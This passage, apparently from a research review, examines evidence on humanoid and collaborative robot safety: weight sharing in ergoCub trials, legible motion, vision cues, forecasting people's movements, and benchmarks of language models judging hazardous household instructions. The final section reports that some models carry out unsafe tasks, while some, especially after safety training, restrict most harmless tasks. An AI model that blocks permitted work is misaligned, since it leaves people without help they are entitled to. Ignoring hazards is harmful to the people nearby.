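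Heavier loads would be a better test of weight sharing. IIT says ergoCub can carry up to about 10 kg. A person holding that weight half a metre from the spine would put about 49 Nm of torque on it. A robot that took half the weight would reduce that torque by about 25 Nm, whatever the robot looked like.

Sartore and colleagues argue that the benefit holds across three people with different builds, but they measured a reduction in only one of them. Another appeared only as a computer model in the design stage. The third walked with the robot while they carried a 2 kg load together, in two trials of 130 and 160 seconds. The average back torque was about 14 Nm both times, which shows that the measurements were repeatable. But nobody measured that person carrying the load alone, and the robot ran without a human model in those trials.

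The closest comparison with another robot is between the working heights of ergoCub and iCub3, because nobody recorded back torque when people lifted with iCub3. The team simulated eight people between 166 and 182 cm tall holding a load at heights from 0.4 to 1.8 m. Back strain was highest at 0.4 m, lowest at around 0.8 m, and stayed low up to about 1.1 m. iCub3 had worked between 0.40 and 0.75 m, and ergoCub works between 0.8 and 1.2 m. This is a good argument for keeping loads at waist height, which a humanoid with the right proportions can do, but so can a lifting table.

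### Harms the design leaves out

The formula used to choose ergoCub's limbs doesn't account for hitting, pinching or falling on someone, and some of its results probably make those accidents worse. In the earlier fall calculation, a rod with ergoCub's height and weight released about 420 J. With iCub3's height and weight, it would release about 320 J. Someone holding the other side of a box from ergoCub stands well within reach of its fall.

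The new proportions also improved walking. ergoCub's longest step was 35 cm, against 28 cm for iCub3, and its quickest took 0.5 seconds, against 0.8 for iCub3. It also drew less motor current, although engineers tuned each robot's controller separately. In another test, it kept walking with a heavy box while someone pushed its arm with about 60 to 100 N of force. Better balance should mean fewer falls. But if ergoCub can combine its longest and quickest steps, it can walk at 0.7 m/s, about twice the speed at which a 60 kg robot could walk into someone's chest without exceeding the cobot limit.

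Lower strain doesn't guarantee fewer injuries. *Las acomodaciones ergonómicas en el lugar de trabajo apenas aportan beneficios*, an article from the Spanish science news service Agencia SINC, reports on a review that found no clear benefit from ergonomic measures for workers' existing complaints or for sick leave. Experts replied that such measures are meant to stop complaints from developing. That is a reasonable defence, but researchers would have to follow workers for months or years to show prevention, and the ergoCub trials measured single lifts. Sartore and colleagues also say that their strain measure may not match how tired or comfortable a person feels.

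Having to wear sensors is another practical limit. A factory could ask its workers to put on instrumented shoes and trackers before a shift, but a hospital couldn't ask that of every visitor who helps move a bed.

### Being liked, and being sold

The ergoCub team and the polling company Ipsos also surveyed 850 people, 500 from manufacturing and 350 from healthcare, about the appearance of four robots. On a ten-point scale, manufacturing respondents gave ergoCub an average of 6.7 and healthcare respondents gave it 6.0. NAO, a small humanoid unsuited to lifting objects with people, came first in both groups, with 7.0 and 6.5. R1, a humanoid without legs, came third, and the two-armed factory robot Baxter came last.

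The survey can't support Sartore and colleagues' conclusion that Baxter's low rating underscores the importance of humanoid form and mobility. The four robots also differ in size, styling and age, and Baxter already has a torso, two arms and a screen for a face. Respondents rated pictures, so their scores are weak evidence of how people would feel holding a box with the robot, and no evidence of how safe that would be. Simplified faces like ergoCub's were the most popular of four styles, chosen by 36 per cent of manufacturing respondents and 41 per cent of healthcare respondents. Nobody tested whether a worker who sees a stressed face understands that she should straighten her back.

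Some of the authors have a financial interest in the design, although the preprint declares no competing interests. Sartore and Daniele Pucci, the corresponding authors, list Generative Bionics, the maker of Gene.01, as an affiliation. According to IIT, Pucci and another author, Marco Maggiali, co-founded the company, where Pucci is chief executive and Maggiali is chief technology officer. The company has raised €70 million and holds exclusive licences to IIT technology, including some developed with INAIL.

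A week after the journal published the study, Generative Bionics (2026) announced Gene.01 as the "first industrial platform to apply this peer-reviewed methodology". The company's first planned version is a welding robot for shipyards. Peer review of ergoCub's design method is not evidence of how safe a different robot is in a different job. The authors' interest doesn't invalidate their measurements, but it is a good reason for an independent group to repeat the lifting trials with more people.

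### Robot arms that respond to posture

Engineers have given models of the human body to robots that look much less like people. Kastritsi, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani (2026), also at IIT, used a single robot arm on a mobile base in *Postural Virtual Fixtures for Ergonomic Physical Interactions with Supernumerary Robotic Bodies*. The arm carries the load or tool, and the person guides the arm by hand.

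The software continuously scores the person's posture, using a smoothed version of a checklist that ergonomists apply to the upper body. It tracks a virtual point that normally moves with the end of the robot's arm. When the person's posture becomes risky, the point stops following, and a simulated spring pulls the arm back towards it. The person feels resistance, which eases as they return to a better position. The robot's base also moves out of the way when the person comes too close.

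Fourteen people tried the system in two studies, which compared it with a controller that ignored posture. They adopted better postures with the feedback, and the researchers also found a learning effect. The robot carried the load in both conditions, so sharing the weight can't explain the difference. The ergoCub trials lacked this comparison, which shows that a human model can help even when the robot doesn't have a human shape. But the robot's resistance could hinder a worker who suddenly has to duck or step aside, since that may require the kind of awkward movement it discourages.

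Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Ergonomics and Manipulability for Upper Limb Postural Optimization*, took a different approach with CURI, a robot with two industrial arms on a mobile base. When a person and CURI hold an object together, the software searches for positions of the person's arms that are easier on the joints but still let the person push strongly in the direction of the load. It scores each posture by the worse of the person's two arms and penalises large changes from the starting posture. The robot then moves the object, and the person's hands move with it.

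Li and colleagues compared muscle activity before and after the adjustment and found a significant improvement. The robot was already helping to hold the object before the adjustment, so the improvement suggests that repositioning the object helped. But the adjusted posture always came second, so practice may have contributed. Li and colleagues call CURI human-like, and it has two arms, but the method depends on moving both ends of an object, which two separate arms could do without a head or torso.

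The three systems can't be ranked by the size of their benefit because the teams made different comparisons. The ergoCub team compared back torque with and without a robot, while the other two teams compared posture or muscle activity with a robot helping in both conditions. ergoCub's 49 per cent reduction therefore doesn't mean that it is better than an arm that produces a smaller improvement in the other kind of test.

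### Shape, model or shared weight?

When the load is heavy, a robot relieves its partner most dependably by sharing the weight, because this relief follows from simple mechanics and doesn't require a sophisticated controller. In *Constraint-Aware Intent Estimation for Dynamic Human-Robot Object Co-Manipulation* (2024), three people carried an object with a robot under several control methods, and every method reduced the effort of lifting. The paper's new method mainly saved time, taking 83 to 97 per cent as long as the others.

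A model of the human body can also help protect a robot's partner by steering them away from harmful postures. The best evidence comes from Kastritsi and colleagues' arm on a mobile base, where the model directly affected what the person felt. In ergoCub's lifting trials, the model's effect can't be separated from those of load sharing, the limited lifting range and ordinary variation between lifts.

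None of these studies shows a benefit from the human shape itself. Height and reach matter because they determine where a person has to hold the load, but an arm on a column can have the same height and reach. A fair test would mount ergoCub's arms on a stable wheeled column and have a dozen or more people lift 10 kg with each version, both with and without the human model running. If the two-legged version did no better, its legs would be worth the risk of falling only if they had some other benefit, such as climbing stairs.

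## Do people predict a humanlike robot's actions more accurately?

In ergoCub's lifting trials, the robot followed the person's hands, but in most shared work the person also has to anticipate the robot. A worker who can tell early where the robot's arm is going can keep her own hand out of its path, so a predictable robot could be safer than an equally heavy and strong one that is less predictable.

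People usually look at an object before they reach for it, so an onlooker often knows the target before the hand has moved far. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) point out in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* that pedestrians use gaze, body orientation and small changes of path to work out how to pass each other. The cues are most informative together. In *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) describe software that predicts which object a person will reach for from where the head and hand point and how the hand moves. It was 85 per cent more accurate than software that used the best single cue.

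An onlooker can also use the speed of a reach to predict where it will end. A person's hand speeds up smoothly, moves fastest about halfway, and slows down again, so someone who sees it begin to slow can guess that about half the distance remains. Many industrial arms instead accelerate quickly, hold a constant speed and then brake. If such an arm spends a fifth of its time speeding up and a fifth slowing down, only an eighth of the distance remains when it starts to brake.

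A robot that copies the human speed profile takes longer to complete a movement when its top speed is limited. The 5 kg arm in the earlier collision example could move at up to 0.84 m/s near someone's chest. At that limit, a 60 cm reach takes about 1.3 seconds with the human profile and 0.9 seconds with the industrial one, because the industrial profile keeps the arm near its top speed for longer.

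In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026) combined two top speeds for a robot arm with two distances from the person, and found that the combination significantly changed how socially acceptable non-experts found the arm. But people can find a movement gentle or polite without being able to predict where it will end.

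### Predictable and legible motion

The movement people expect can differ from the one that best reveals a goal. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable motion, which an observer expects once she knows the goal, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early. Predictable motion maximizes P(motion | goal), while legible motion maximizes P(goal | motion).

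To calculate the second quantity, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, assume that observers expect a robot to move efficiently. The probability an observer assigns to a goal G is then

P(G | motion so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[C + V_G(now) − V_G(start)])

Here C is the cost of the movement so far, V_G(now) is the lowest cost of reaching G from the present position, and V_G(start) is the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. The bracket therefore measures the detour the robot would be making if G were its goal, and a larger detour makes G less plausible. P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved, and ∝ means that the results must be scaled to add up to one.

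Suppose two cups stand 60 cm in front of a robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left of centre and the other 10 cm to the right. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup, but an observer at first thinks both are equally likely. For simplicity, only the length of the path matters, and each centimetre of detour halves a goal's plausibility. The table shows what the observer should believe once the hand has moved 20 cm forward.

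| Path to the right-hand cup | Hand's position, right of centre | Added length of the whole reach | Probability of the right-hand cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 3.3 cm | none | 75% |
| Bowed to the right | 10 cm | 1.5 cm | 96% |
| Bowed widely to the right | 20 cm | 8.7 cm | 99.8% |

A hand heading for the left-hand cup would have gone only 1.6 cm out of its way by following the straight path, so the odds are about 3 to 1 that the hand is heading for the right-hand cup. On the slightly bowed path, the odds are 26 to 1. The bowed reach makes the target clearer, although it is longer and less like a human reach, which usually follows a nearly straight line.

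The last row shows a weakness in the formula. A hand that swings out so far might seem to be heading for neither cup, but the formula leaves out that possibility, so C is the same for both cups and cancels. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) dealt with this by limiting how far a path could depart from the expected one. Exaggeration within that limit made the goal significantly easier for novices to infer, but when a path went beyond it, they became confused and less confident about the goal. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a newer method that lets a designer choose how much a reach reveals about its goal, but tests it only in simulation.

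### Legible motion in practice

Dragan and colleagues tested legible motion with HERB, a robot with two arms on a mobile base. Eighteen people each filled tea orders with it. HERB fetched one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which cup it was reaching for and collect the matching ingredients. Everyone worked with legible, predictable and "functional" motions, which all took the same amount of time. A functional motion only had to reach the cup without hitting anything, and the researchers deliberately chose misleading examples.

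When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33 per cent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were faster. When the cups were far apart, legible motion made no difference, because a direct reach was already clear enough. The time to complete the whole order didn't fall significantly. Some people guessed the cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check.

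How safe people felt was a poor guide to how well they could anticipate the arm. Legible motion did not make them feel safer than predictable motion did. People kept working during HERB's erratic functional movements, although some leaned away from the arm. They complained mainly that the robot was hard to coordinate with, and one said it "tricked me". Dragan and colleagues suggest that the laboratory setting may have led people to trust the robot too much.

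People also misremembered what they had expected. Those who found legible motion easy to work with also tended to rate it as more predictable, and some called it direct or efficient. But when 16 other people thought about the reach they expected before watching it on video, they chose the predictable version about 70 per cent of the time. A questionnaire given after a task may therefore measure how smoothly the work went rather than how well people predicted the robot's movements.

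In an earlier online test that bears more directly on human-likeness, viewers drew the path they expected a hand to take to one of two objects. For a person, they mostly drew a straight line. For the robot HERB, some drew straight lines and others curves. Five people explained what they expected of HERB, and each gave a different account. One thought its large hand would swing wide to avoid knocking over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. HERB's arms and hands were not enough to make people expect it to reach like a person. People might predict a more human-looking robot's movements more accurately, but only if it also moves as they expect.

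Passing someone in a corridor is more complicated than reaching for a cup, because both people are moving and may be distracted. Goyal and colleagues studied this with the Stretch 2, a wheeled robot that does not look human. Participants walked back and forth along a hallway to place coloured stickers at each end, and met the robot head-on each time. In the first study, with 45 people, the robot's path emphasised either its destination or the side on which it would pass. People walked more smoothly when the path showed the passing side, especially when the robot updated its choice as they moved. They also rated the robot as more competent and less demanding.

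The result makes sense, because an oncoming robot in a hallway is obviously heading for the other end, and the pedestrian needs to know whether to step left or right. People may show each other which side they will take with a glance or a turn of the shoulders, but the robot did it by moving over early.

A second study, also with 45 people, examined distraction. The inference formula can represent distraction by making each detour count for less. Suppose that, in the earlier example, it took 3 cm of detour to halve a cup's plausibility instead of 1 cm. An observer would then give the right-hand cup a probability of only 59 per cent after the straight reach. The slightly bowed reach would raise that to 75 per cent, the same as for an attentive observer watching a straight reach. Goyal and colleagues found that legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings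 of the robot didn't consistently improve. Smooth walking is a better sign of coordination than a rating, but the researchers did not measure injuries, and no visual cue can help a person who never looks up.

Legible motion can also expose a robot's mistakes. Liu, Li and colleagues (*Legible Shared Autonomy*, 2026) studied robot arms that help people with motor impairments pick things up. The user steers with a joystick while the robot guesses which object they want and helps move the arm towards it. If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, the user can't tell from a direct reach which one the robot has chosen. Their method favours movements that would be likely if the user wanted the chosen object and unlikely if they wanted any other. The user can then see which object the robot has chosen, and either correct it early or let go of the joystick if the choice is right.

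In tests with 20 people in simulation and 15 using a real six-jointed arm, users needed less effort to control the robot and understood its guess better than with ordinary assistance. The early warning is also useful for safety, but letting go gives the robot full control, so a user who misreads its movement could let go at the wrong moment.

The tea-order, hallway and joystick experiments each varied how a robot moved, not the robot itself, so they don't show whether a more humanlike robot would be easier to predict. The benefits came from motion designed to distinguish one possible goal from another, and such motion worked on a two-armed robot, a wheeled robot and a single arm.

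### Gaze and gesture

A robot's head could still give cues that its arm can't. In a handover, the receiver needs to know where the object will be, when to take it, and whether the giver is ready to let go. The robot could glance towards the handover point to show where the object will be before its arm moves, and glance at the receiver to help them judge when to take it.

Such cues seem to help most when a task is hard. Qureshi and Dautenhahn (2025), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe an experiment by Henny Admoni in which a robot looked or pointed at things during a memory task. These cues made little difference when the task was easy, but more when people had a lot to remember or were interrupted. They also describe a comparison by Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten in which humanlike gestures affected people's perceptions, emotions and behaviour more than coloured lights did. That supports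 using humanlike signals, but people who react more strongly to a robot don't necessarily predict its actions more accurately. In Qureshi and Dautenhahn's own study, 15 people watched videos of a simulated NAO robot that clapped, shook its head or changed colour to comment on their choice of breakfast ingredients. The results suggest that combining signals makes feedback clearer, but the participants didn't have to avoid a moving robot.

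A robot needs only an arm to make some of the clearest gestures. Nguyen and colleagues report that touching an object or holding it up is a particularly effective way for a robot to show which one it means. In *ExpressMM*, Pashangpour, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a small arm on a wheeled base expressive behaviours such as presenting a tool, waiting and retreating. A classroom audience watched it hold and return a screwdriver during an assembly task, and reported that its intentions were clear and its behaviour predictable and safe. But the person working with the robot was a researcher, and the audience only had to watch, which is easier than taking a tool from a moving arm.

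### What people think a robot can see

A head and eyes can also make people overestimate what a robot senses. Someone who wrongly thinks the robot has noticed her, or can hear a warning from behind it, may step into its path expecting it to stop.

*Robotic Vision for Human-Robot Interaction and Collaboration* (2023) warns that people may think a robot can see everything around it when it can see only a small area. People have a field of view of more than 180 degrees, but the humanoid robot Pepper's main camera covers only 54.4 degrees, a strip about 1 m wide at a distance of 1 m. Someone standing at the robot's shoulder is well outside that view. Other sensors may still detect her, but she can't tell that by looking at the robot's eyes.

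Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, measured how well people judge the limits of a robot's vision. Forty-one people assembled a model aeroplane using parts and tools on a table in front of Pepper. They asked the robot to hand over each item they guessed it could see, and said they would fetch the others themselves. They wore headsets that could add virtual markers to the robot or the table. Each person made one guess without markers and one with each of three marker designs, and nobody learned whether a guess was right.

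| What people saw | Correct guesses | Average confidence, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper's ordinary face | 66% | 5.7 |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 5.6 |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 5.3 |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 81% | 6.2 |
| Blocks on the table at the limits of view | 95% | 5.9 |

With the ordinary face, people did little better than if they had always assumed that Pepper could see the item, which would have been right about 63 per cent of the time given how the items were placed. They were about as confident when a third of them were wrong as when nearly all were right, so asking workers whether they understand what a robot can see may not reveal their mistakes.

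The deeper eye sockets, set to match the camera's real field of view, worked better than the other head design. Wang and colleagues suggest that people could imagine the robot's view by comparing its eyes with their own. A humanlike feature can thus improve people's predictions if its geometry is accurate. Markers on the table worked better still, but only 20 people used them, always after the ordinary face and both head designs, so practice may have helped. Participants also sat more than 3 m away and judged whether the robot could see objects, whereas someone walking past a robot has less time to judge whether it has detected her.

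Designers could avoid the mismatch by giving robots all-round vision. In their *Humanoid Factors* framework, Liu and colleagues instead recommend prioritizing a forward-facing camera, because humanoids have limited computing power and because a shared viewpoint makes interaction more natural. Other sensors would then cover more of the surroundings. A simple proximity sensor at the back could protect someone behind the robot even if it never turned its head.

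### Showing what the robot knows

Signals that don't imitate people can be more precise than a face. A projector can draw a robot's planned path on the floor, lights can indicate a turn, and a headset can show a robot hidden behind a shelf. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did a task faster and more accurately when a headset, rather than a flat screen, showed them the robot's planned movements. Headsets are practical for some trained workers, but hospital visitors would need a signal everyone can see, such as a projected line.

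Artificial signals can mislead people too. The panels that joined Pepper's eyes to the table marked the edges of its view, but some people took them for beams of vision. They concluded that Pepper could see the objects behind the panels, which were the ones it couldn't see. Four people guessed wrongly with this design, which shows how hard it is to invent a sign that needs no explanation. People took about five seconds longer to interpret the blocks on the table than the panels, a delay too long for a warning about an approaching robot.

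Giving people more information about a robot doesn't always help, either. In the online survey reported in *Why robots should be technical* (2020), people tried to identify and explain a robot's errors. Seeing the robot's current internal states distracted them, which made their explanations worse. A manual-like description of how the robot worked didn't help on its own. The paper still argues for telling people about a robot's technical limits instead of pretending that it has human abilities.

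The robot could also explain its limits when they matter. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) suggests that when people overestimate a humanlike robot's abilities, it could describe what it perceives or use less humanlike explanations. For example, "My camera can't see the left side of the table" would be more useful than "I didn't notice". The proposal still needs testing, because the study measured which explanations people expected, and those may not be the most useful ones.

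Even a short explanation may come too late for someone crossing a robot's path. A light that comes on only while the robot is tracking her would show her whether it has detected her. The light would have to go out when tracking fails, and she would have to know that no light means she should keep clear.

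## How can a robot handle people who behave unexpectedly?

Clear signals from a robot protect only people who notice and understand them. In a care home, some residents won't look up, and others will see the robot and do something its designers didn't plan for. The robot has to predict what people might do and keep a safety margin in case it is wrong.

### People without training

A care-home resident may use the robot's arm as a handrail, a visitor may step in front of it to see whether it stops, and a grandchild may put a finger in its elbow joint. Safety engineers call this reasonably foreseeable misuse, and designers have to plan for it. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that ISO 13482, the standard for personal-care robots, covers such misuse and considers pets and property as well as people.

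Clutter creates dangers that a collision check can miss. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm could follow a path that touches nothing and still drag the pitcher off the table. A robot also has to handle interruptions. If a resident cancels a request while the robot is carrying hot tea, the robot still has to put the tea down somewhere safe.

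Instructions can also leave out the most important details. Rachman and colleagues open their essay in an imagined care home in 2036, where a resident tells a robot, "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." She doesn't give a temperature, and she may not feel heat well enough to notice that the water is scalding. Britain's Health and Safety Executive warns that vulnerable people risk serious injury if they bathe in water above 44 °C. The robot also needs to know whether she can get into the bath alone. A sensible response would be to run the water at a safe temperature and call a carer before she gets in.

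Some safeguards don't depend on the robot's judgement. A mixing valve that limits the water to 44 °C works even if the robot has misunderstood the request. But the valve can't prevent a fall or a drowning, so the robot still needs to understand something about the person it is helping.

### Forecasting the next second

The simplest model of a person predicts where their body will be over the next second or so. In Lopez and colleagues' system for a robot arm, a depth camera locates the person's hand, and a neural network uses its recent positions to predict the next few. For each step, the planner looks for a flat surface that would separate the predicted hand from the arm, and keeps the arm a fixed distance behind that surface. Every plan must also end with the arm at rest, so that the arm can stop before a predicted collision.

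An early experiment showed that planning around people can improve both safety and efficiency. In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human–Robot Collaboration*, Lasota and Shah (2015) had 20 people share a task with a robot arm. In one condition, the robot steered around the space its partner was expected to use next. Teams finished 5.6 per cent faster than with ordinary planning, the person and robot moved at the same time 19.9 per cent more, and the average distance between them was 15.1 per cent greater. People also felt safer and more satisfied.

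The participants were cooperating on a known task, so the experiment provides little evidence about unexpected behavior. A few very close approaches can also occur without changing the average distance much.

### Why a good average is not enough

Suppose a forecasting method is wrong by 5 cm on 999 occasions and by 80 cm on the thousandth, when someone stumbles. Its average error is 5.1 cm. A developer who chose between methods by average error would barely notice the failure most likely to hurt someone.

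The average can also be a place where nobody will go. If half the people who reach a junction turn left and half turn right, the forecast with the smallest average squared error puts the next person straight ahead, in the wall. A robot waiting to one side would then have too little warning of a person turning towards it. Someone who turns back causes a similar problem. If a resident is walking away at 1.2 m/s, the forecast puts her 1.2 m further off after a second. If she remembers her glasses and stops, the forecast is wrong by most of that distance before she starts to return.

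The robot therefore needs to estimate how wrong its forecast might be, and keep further away when that error is likely to be larger. Suppose its errors in forecasting how close a person will come follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A 10 cm margin is then too small about 2 per cent of the time. If the person starts moving erratically and the standard deviation rises to 15 cm, the same margin is too small 25 per cent of the time. Widening the margin to 30 cm brings that back to 2 per cent. In one experiment, margins that widened as predictions became less certain cut violations of the robot's safety zone about tenfold.

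This works only if the robot estimates its uncertainty correctly. A network that was not trained on stumbles may make a wrong forecast with high confidence when someone stumbles. The robot can compare each forecast with what the person actually did and widen its safety margin as soon as the two differ. It can also keep a minimum margin, whatever the forecast, based on how far a person could move in any direction before the robot stops.

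Slowing down also helps, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. An arm that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 25 cm to stop from 1 m/s, but only about 6 cm from 0.5 m/s. It also gives the robot more time to observe the person and correct its forecast. Stopping completely is less straightforward for a humanoid. Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* (2026) points out that even returning to a neutral standing pose can be risky when people surround the robot or it is holding something.

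A robot might slow down earlier if it recognised signs of trouble. In the collection of 126 risky events described earlier, Wen found 241 warning signs. About 15 per cent came from the person, such as reaching in suddenly or looking away, and most of the rest came from the robot's balance, grip or perception. In 73 per cent of the accidents, two or more signs overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Wen estimates the probability of an accident as

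P = (1 − e^(−cq)) / (1 + e^(−a(m−b)))

where m is the number of different kinds of warning sign, q is how often signs have appeared in a recent period, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. The top of the fraction grows as signs recur, and the bottom shrinks as more kinds appear together. With three kinds present, the estimate is about 0.8, and the robot moves more cautiously as it rises.

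The estimate may be much too high for daily use. Wen collected only events in which something went wrong, so the data can't show how often people look away or reach in without harm. If they often do this in ordinary work, the robot will spend much of the day slowing down unnecessarily. Wen tested the method on a simulated fall, which couldn't show the rate of false alarms among real people.

A robot can also be too cautious. If it needs 60 cm of clearance on each side, it can't pass anyone in a narrow corridor, and staff may push past it or switch off its safeguards when it blocks their way.

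### Inferring a goal

A robot can predict a person's movements further ahead if it knows what she is trying to do. To work this out, it watches her and picks, from a list of possible goals, the one that best fits her movement so far. This reverses the roles in the earlier example of the two cups.

*Fast Target Prediction of Human Reaching Motion for Cooperative Human-Robot Manipulation Tasks* (Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah, 2015) describes software that predicts what a person is reaching for by comparing the movement with a library of recorded reaches. The library holds the arm's average position at each moment of a reach and how much that position varies. In the first third of the movement (less than half a second), the software picked the correct target at least 70 per cent of the time, on average. That is early enough for a robot to choose a different path, but a robot that relied on the prediction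 alone would be wrong in up to three reaches out of ten.

Goal inference fails most seriously when the person's real goal isn't on the robot's list. If the person in the cup example reached along the slightly bowed path because she had lost her balance and was grabbing for the edge of the table, the formula would still give the right-hand cup a probability of 96 per cent. The robot might then move its arm into the space she needs.

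Adding "something else" to the list helps. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents another approach, in which the robot keeps estimating how well its model explains the person's recent movement. When someone swerves around an obstacle that the model doesn't include, the fit gets worse, and the predictions spread out over more of the room. The robot then keeps further away without having to work out why the person swerved.

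### Inferring what a person knows

Two people with the same goal may act differently because they know different things. If a nurse moves a resident's glasses from the table to a drawer while the resident is out, the resident will look for them on the table when she returns. A robot that assumes she knows where they are will expect her to go to the drawer. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to reason about what others know and believe.

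Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) turned this reasoning into a calculation in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*. They treat a person as someone who acts sensibly given her beliefs and desires, and work backwards from her actions:

P(belief, desire | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

In one experiment, people watched animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. In one animation, he walks past a Korean food truck, looks around a corner, finds a Lebanese truck there and returns to the Korean one. Most observers would conclude that he wanted Mexican food and had hoped to find a Mexican truck around the corner. A forecast based only on his direction would have failed when he turned back, but the turn makes sense given his mistaken hope.

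The model's estimates of what the student wanted closely matched the observers' judgements, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. For what he believed, the correlation was 0.76. When the model assumed that he knew where every truck was, the correlation for beliefs fell to 0.11. This is good evidence that a model needs to represent false beliefs to reproduce human judgements about them. But the experiment compared the model with observers, not with what a real person was thinking, and the students were simple figures in a small world with few options.

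In a real home, a resident's beliefs are hard to infer because many beliefs can lead to the same action. A resident who walks towards the robot may expect it to stop, may not have noticed it, or may have forgotten that it can move, so the safest assumption is that she won't avoid it.

To avoid collisions, a robot often only needs to estimate whether a person could have seen it, based on the direction of her head and anything blocking her view. If she has her back to the robot, it should allow for her stepping backwards. She may not have noticed the robot even if she is facing it, so it should still keep at least the minimum safety margin.

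None of these methods requires the robot to think like a human. The hand forecaster finds patterns in a list of positions, and the reaching library compares movements with stored averages. The belief model comes closest because it represents what a person wants and knows, but it calculates probabilities that people don't consciously work out. Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso argued that a humanlike way of thinking would make a robot's reasons easier to understand. That may be true for explanations, but when someone stumbles, the robot has to estimate where her body could go next, and an upper limit on how fast people can move is more dependable for that than a model of what she is thinking.

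### Judging an instruction in context

A robot that can predict how people move still has to decide whether to do what they ask. Developers increasingly leave that decision to large AI models that process language and images and direct the robot's other software. Such a model might recognise that a frail resident shouldn't have a very hot bath, even though nobody wrote a rule about baths.

The danger often comes from the surroundings. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes a robot told to clean a kitchen sink that has an electric blender in it. Wiping the sink is safe only after the robot has moved the blender. Early systems often missed such dangers or went ahead anyway. In SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test with 450 hazardous household tasks, these systems refused only 5 to 10 per cent of the hazardous instructions, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

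Google DeepMind has developed a series of tests called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, in which researchers gave models written rules of conduct called constitutions. With the best constitution, a model's answers matched the desired ones 84.3 per cent of the time.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which draws on reports from American emergency departments, such as that of a three-year-old found with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. Three leading models identified the most likely injury from a written description 92.3 per cent of the time on average. They did worse with video, where GPT-5's accuracy dropped by 40 per cent. When the researchers stated a robot's physical limits and asked which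 objects in a picture it could handle, the models' answers violated those limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. A model may therefore identify the danger of lifting a heavy box from a written description but fail to recognise a heavy box in front of it.

Newer models still make many mistakes. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could choose the right response to an instruction paired with either a single image (1,092 cases) or a sequence of images (540 cases). Depending on the case, the right response was to go ahead, refuse, ask a question or take precautions. In the sequences, it could also be to recover from a failure or hand over to a person. To be fully correct, an answer had to give the right kind of response, identify the danger and propose a workable next step. The table shows results for the sequences.

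| Model | Right kind of response | Fully correct | Went ahead when it should have refused, asked, taken precautions or handed over | Restricted a harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.4% | 61.5% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 57.2% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small model | 36.5% | 13.1% | 23.2% | 47.4% |
| The same small model after safety training | 53.3% | 27.4% | 0.0% | 71.9% |

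Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score of the 16 existing models on both parts of the test, with 56.1 per cent fully correct on single images. It rarely ignored a danger, but it restricted many harmless tasks and handed 22.2 per cent of recoverable failures to a person. Safety training stopped the small model from going straight ahead in dangerous sequences, but also led it to restrict nearly three-quarters of the harmless ones. A care home might accept some unnecessary calls for help, but a robot that called a nurse for most requests would save the nurse little work.

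Cui and colleagues required a "fully correct" answer to name only half of the precautions on their list, so it could still leave out an important one. For the bath, an answer that mentioned the temperature but not calling a carer could pass. The images were computer-generated, and no robot had to carry out the proposed action.

### Asking, refusing and stopping

When an instruction is unclear, the robot can ask. If a resident says "bring me my pills" and there are two boxes on the table, a guess could poison her. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests a prompt that tells a model not to act when several objects fit the request or when it would have to invent a missing fact. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that the robot can look from another angle or test something gently. All of these take time and may carry risks. A resident with dementia may also confidently give the wrong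 answer, so for medicines the robot should check with a carer or the prescription record instead.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind announced another test, ASIMOV-Agentic. It measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands to a robot, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new model can halt a humanoid when someone is nearby and resume when the area is clear. This is useful, but the robot stops only if the model detects the person in time.

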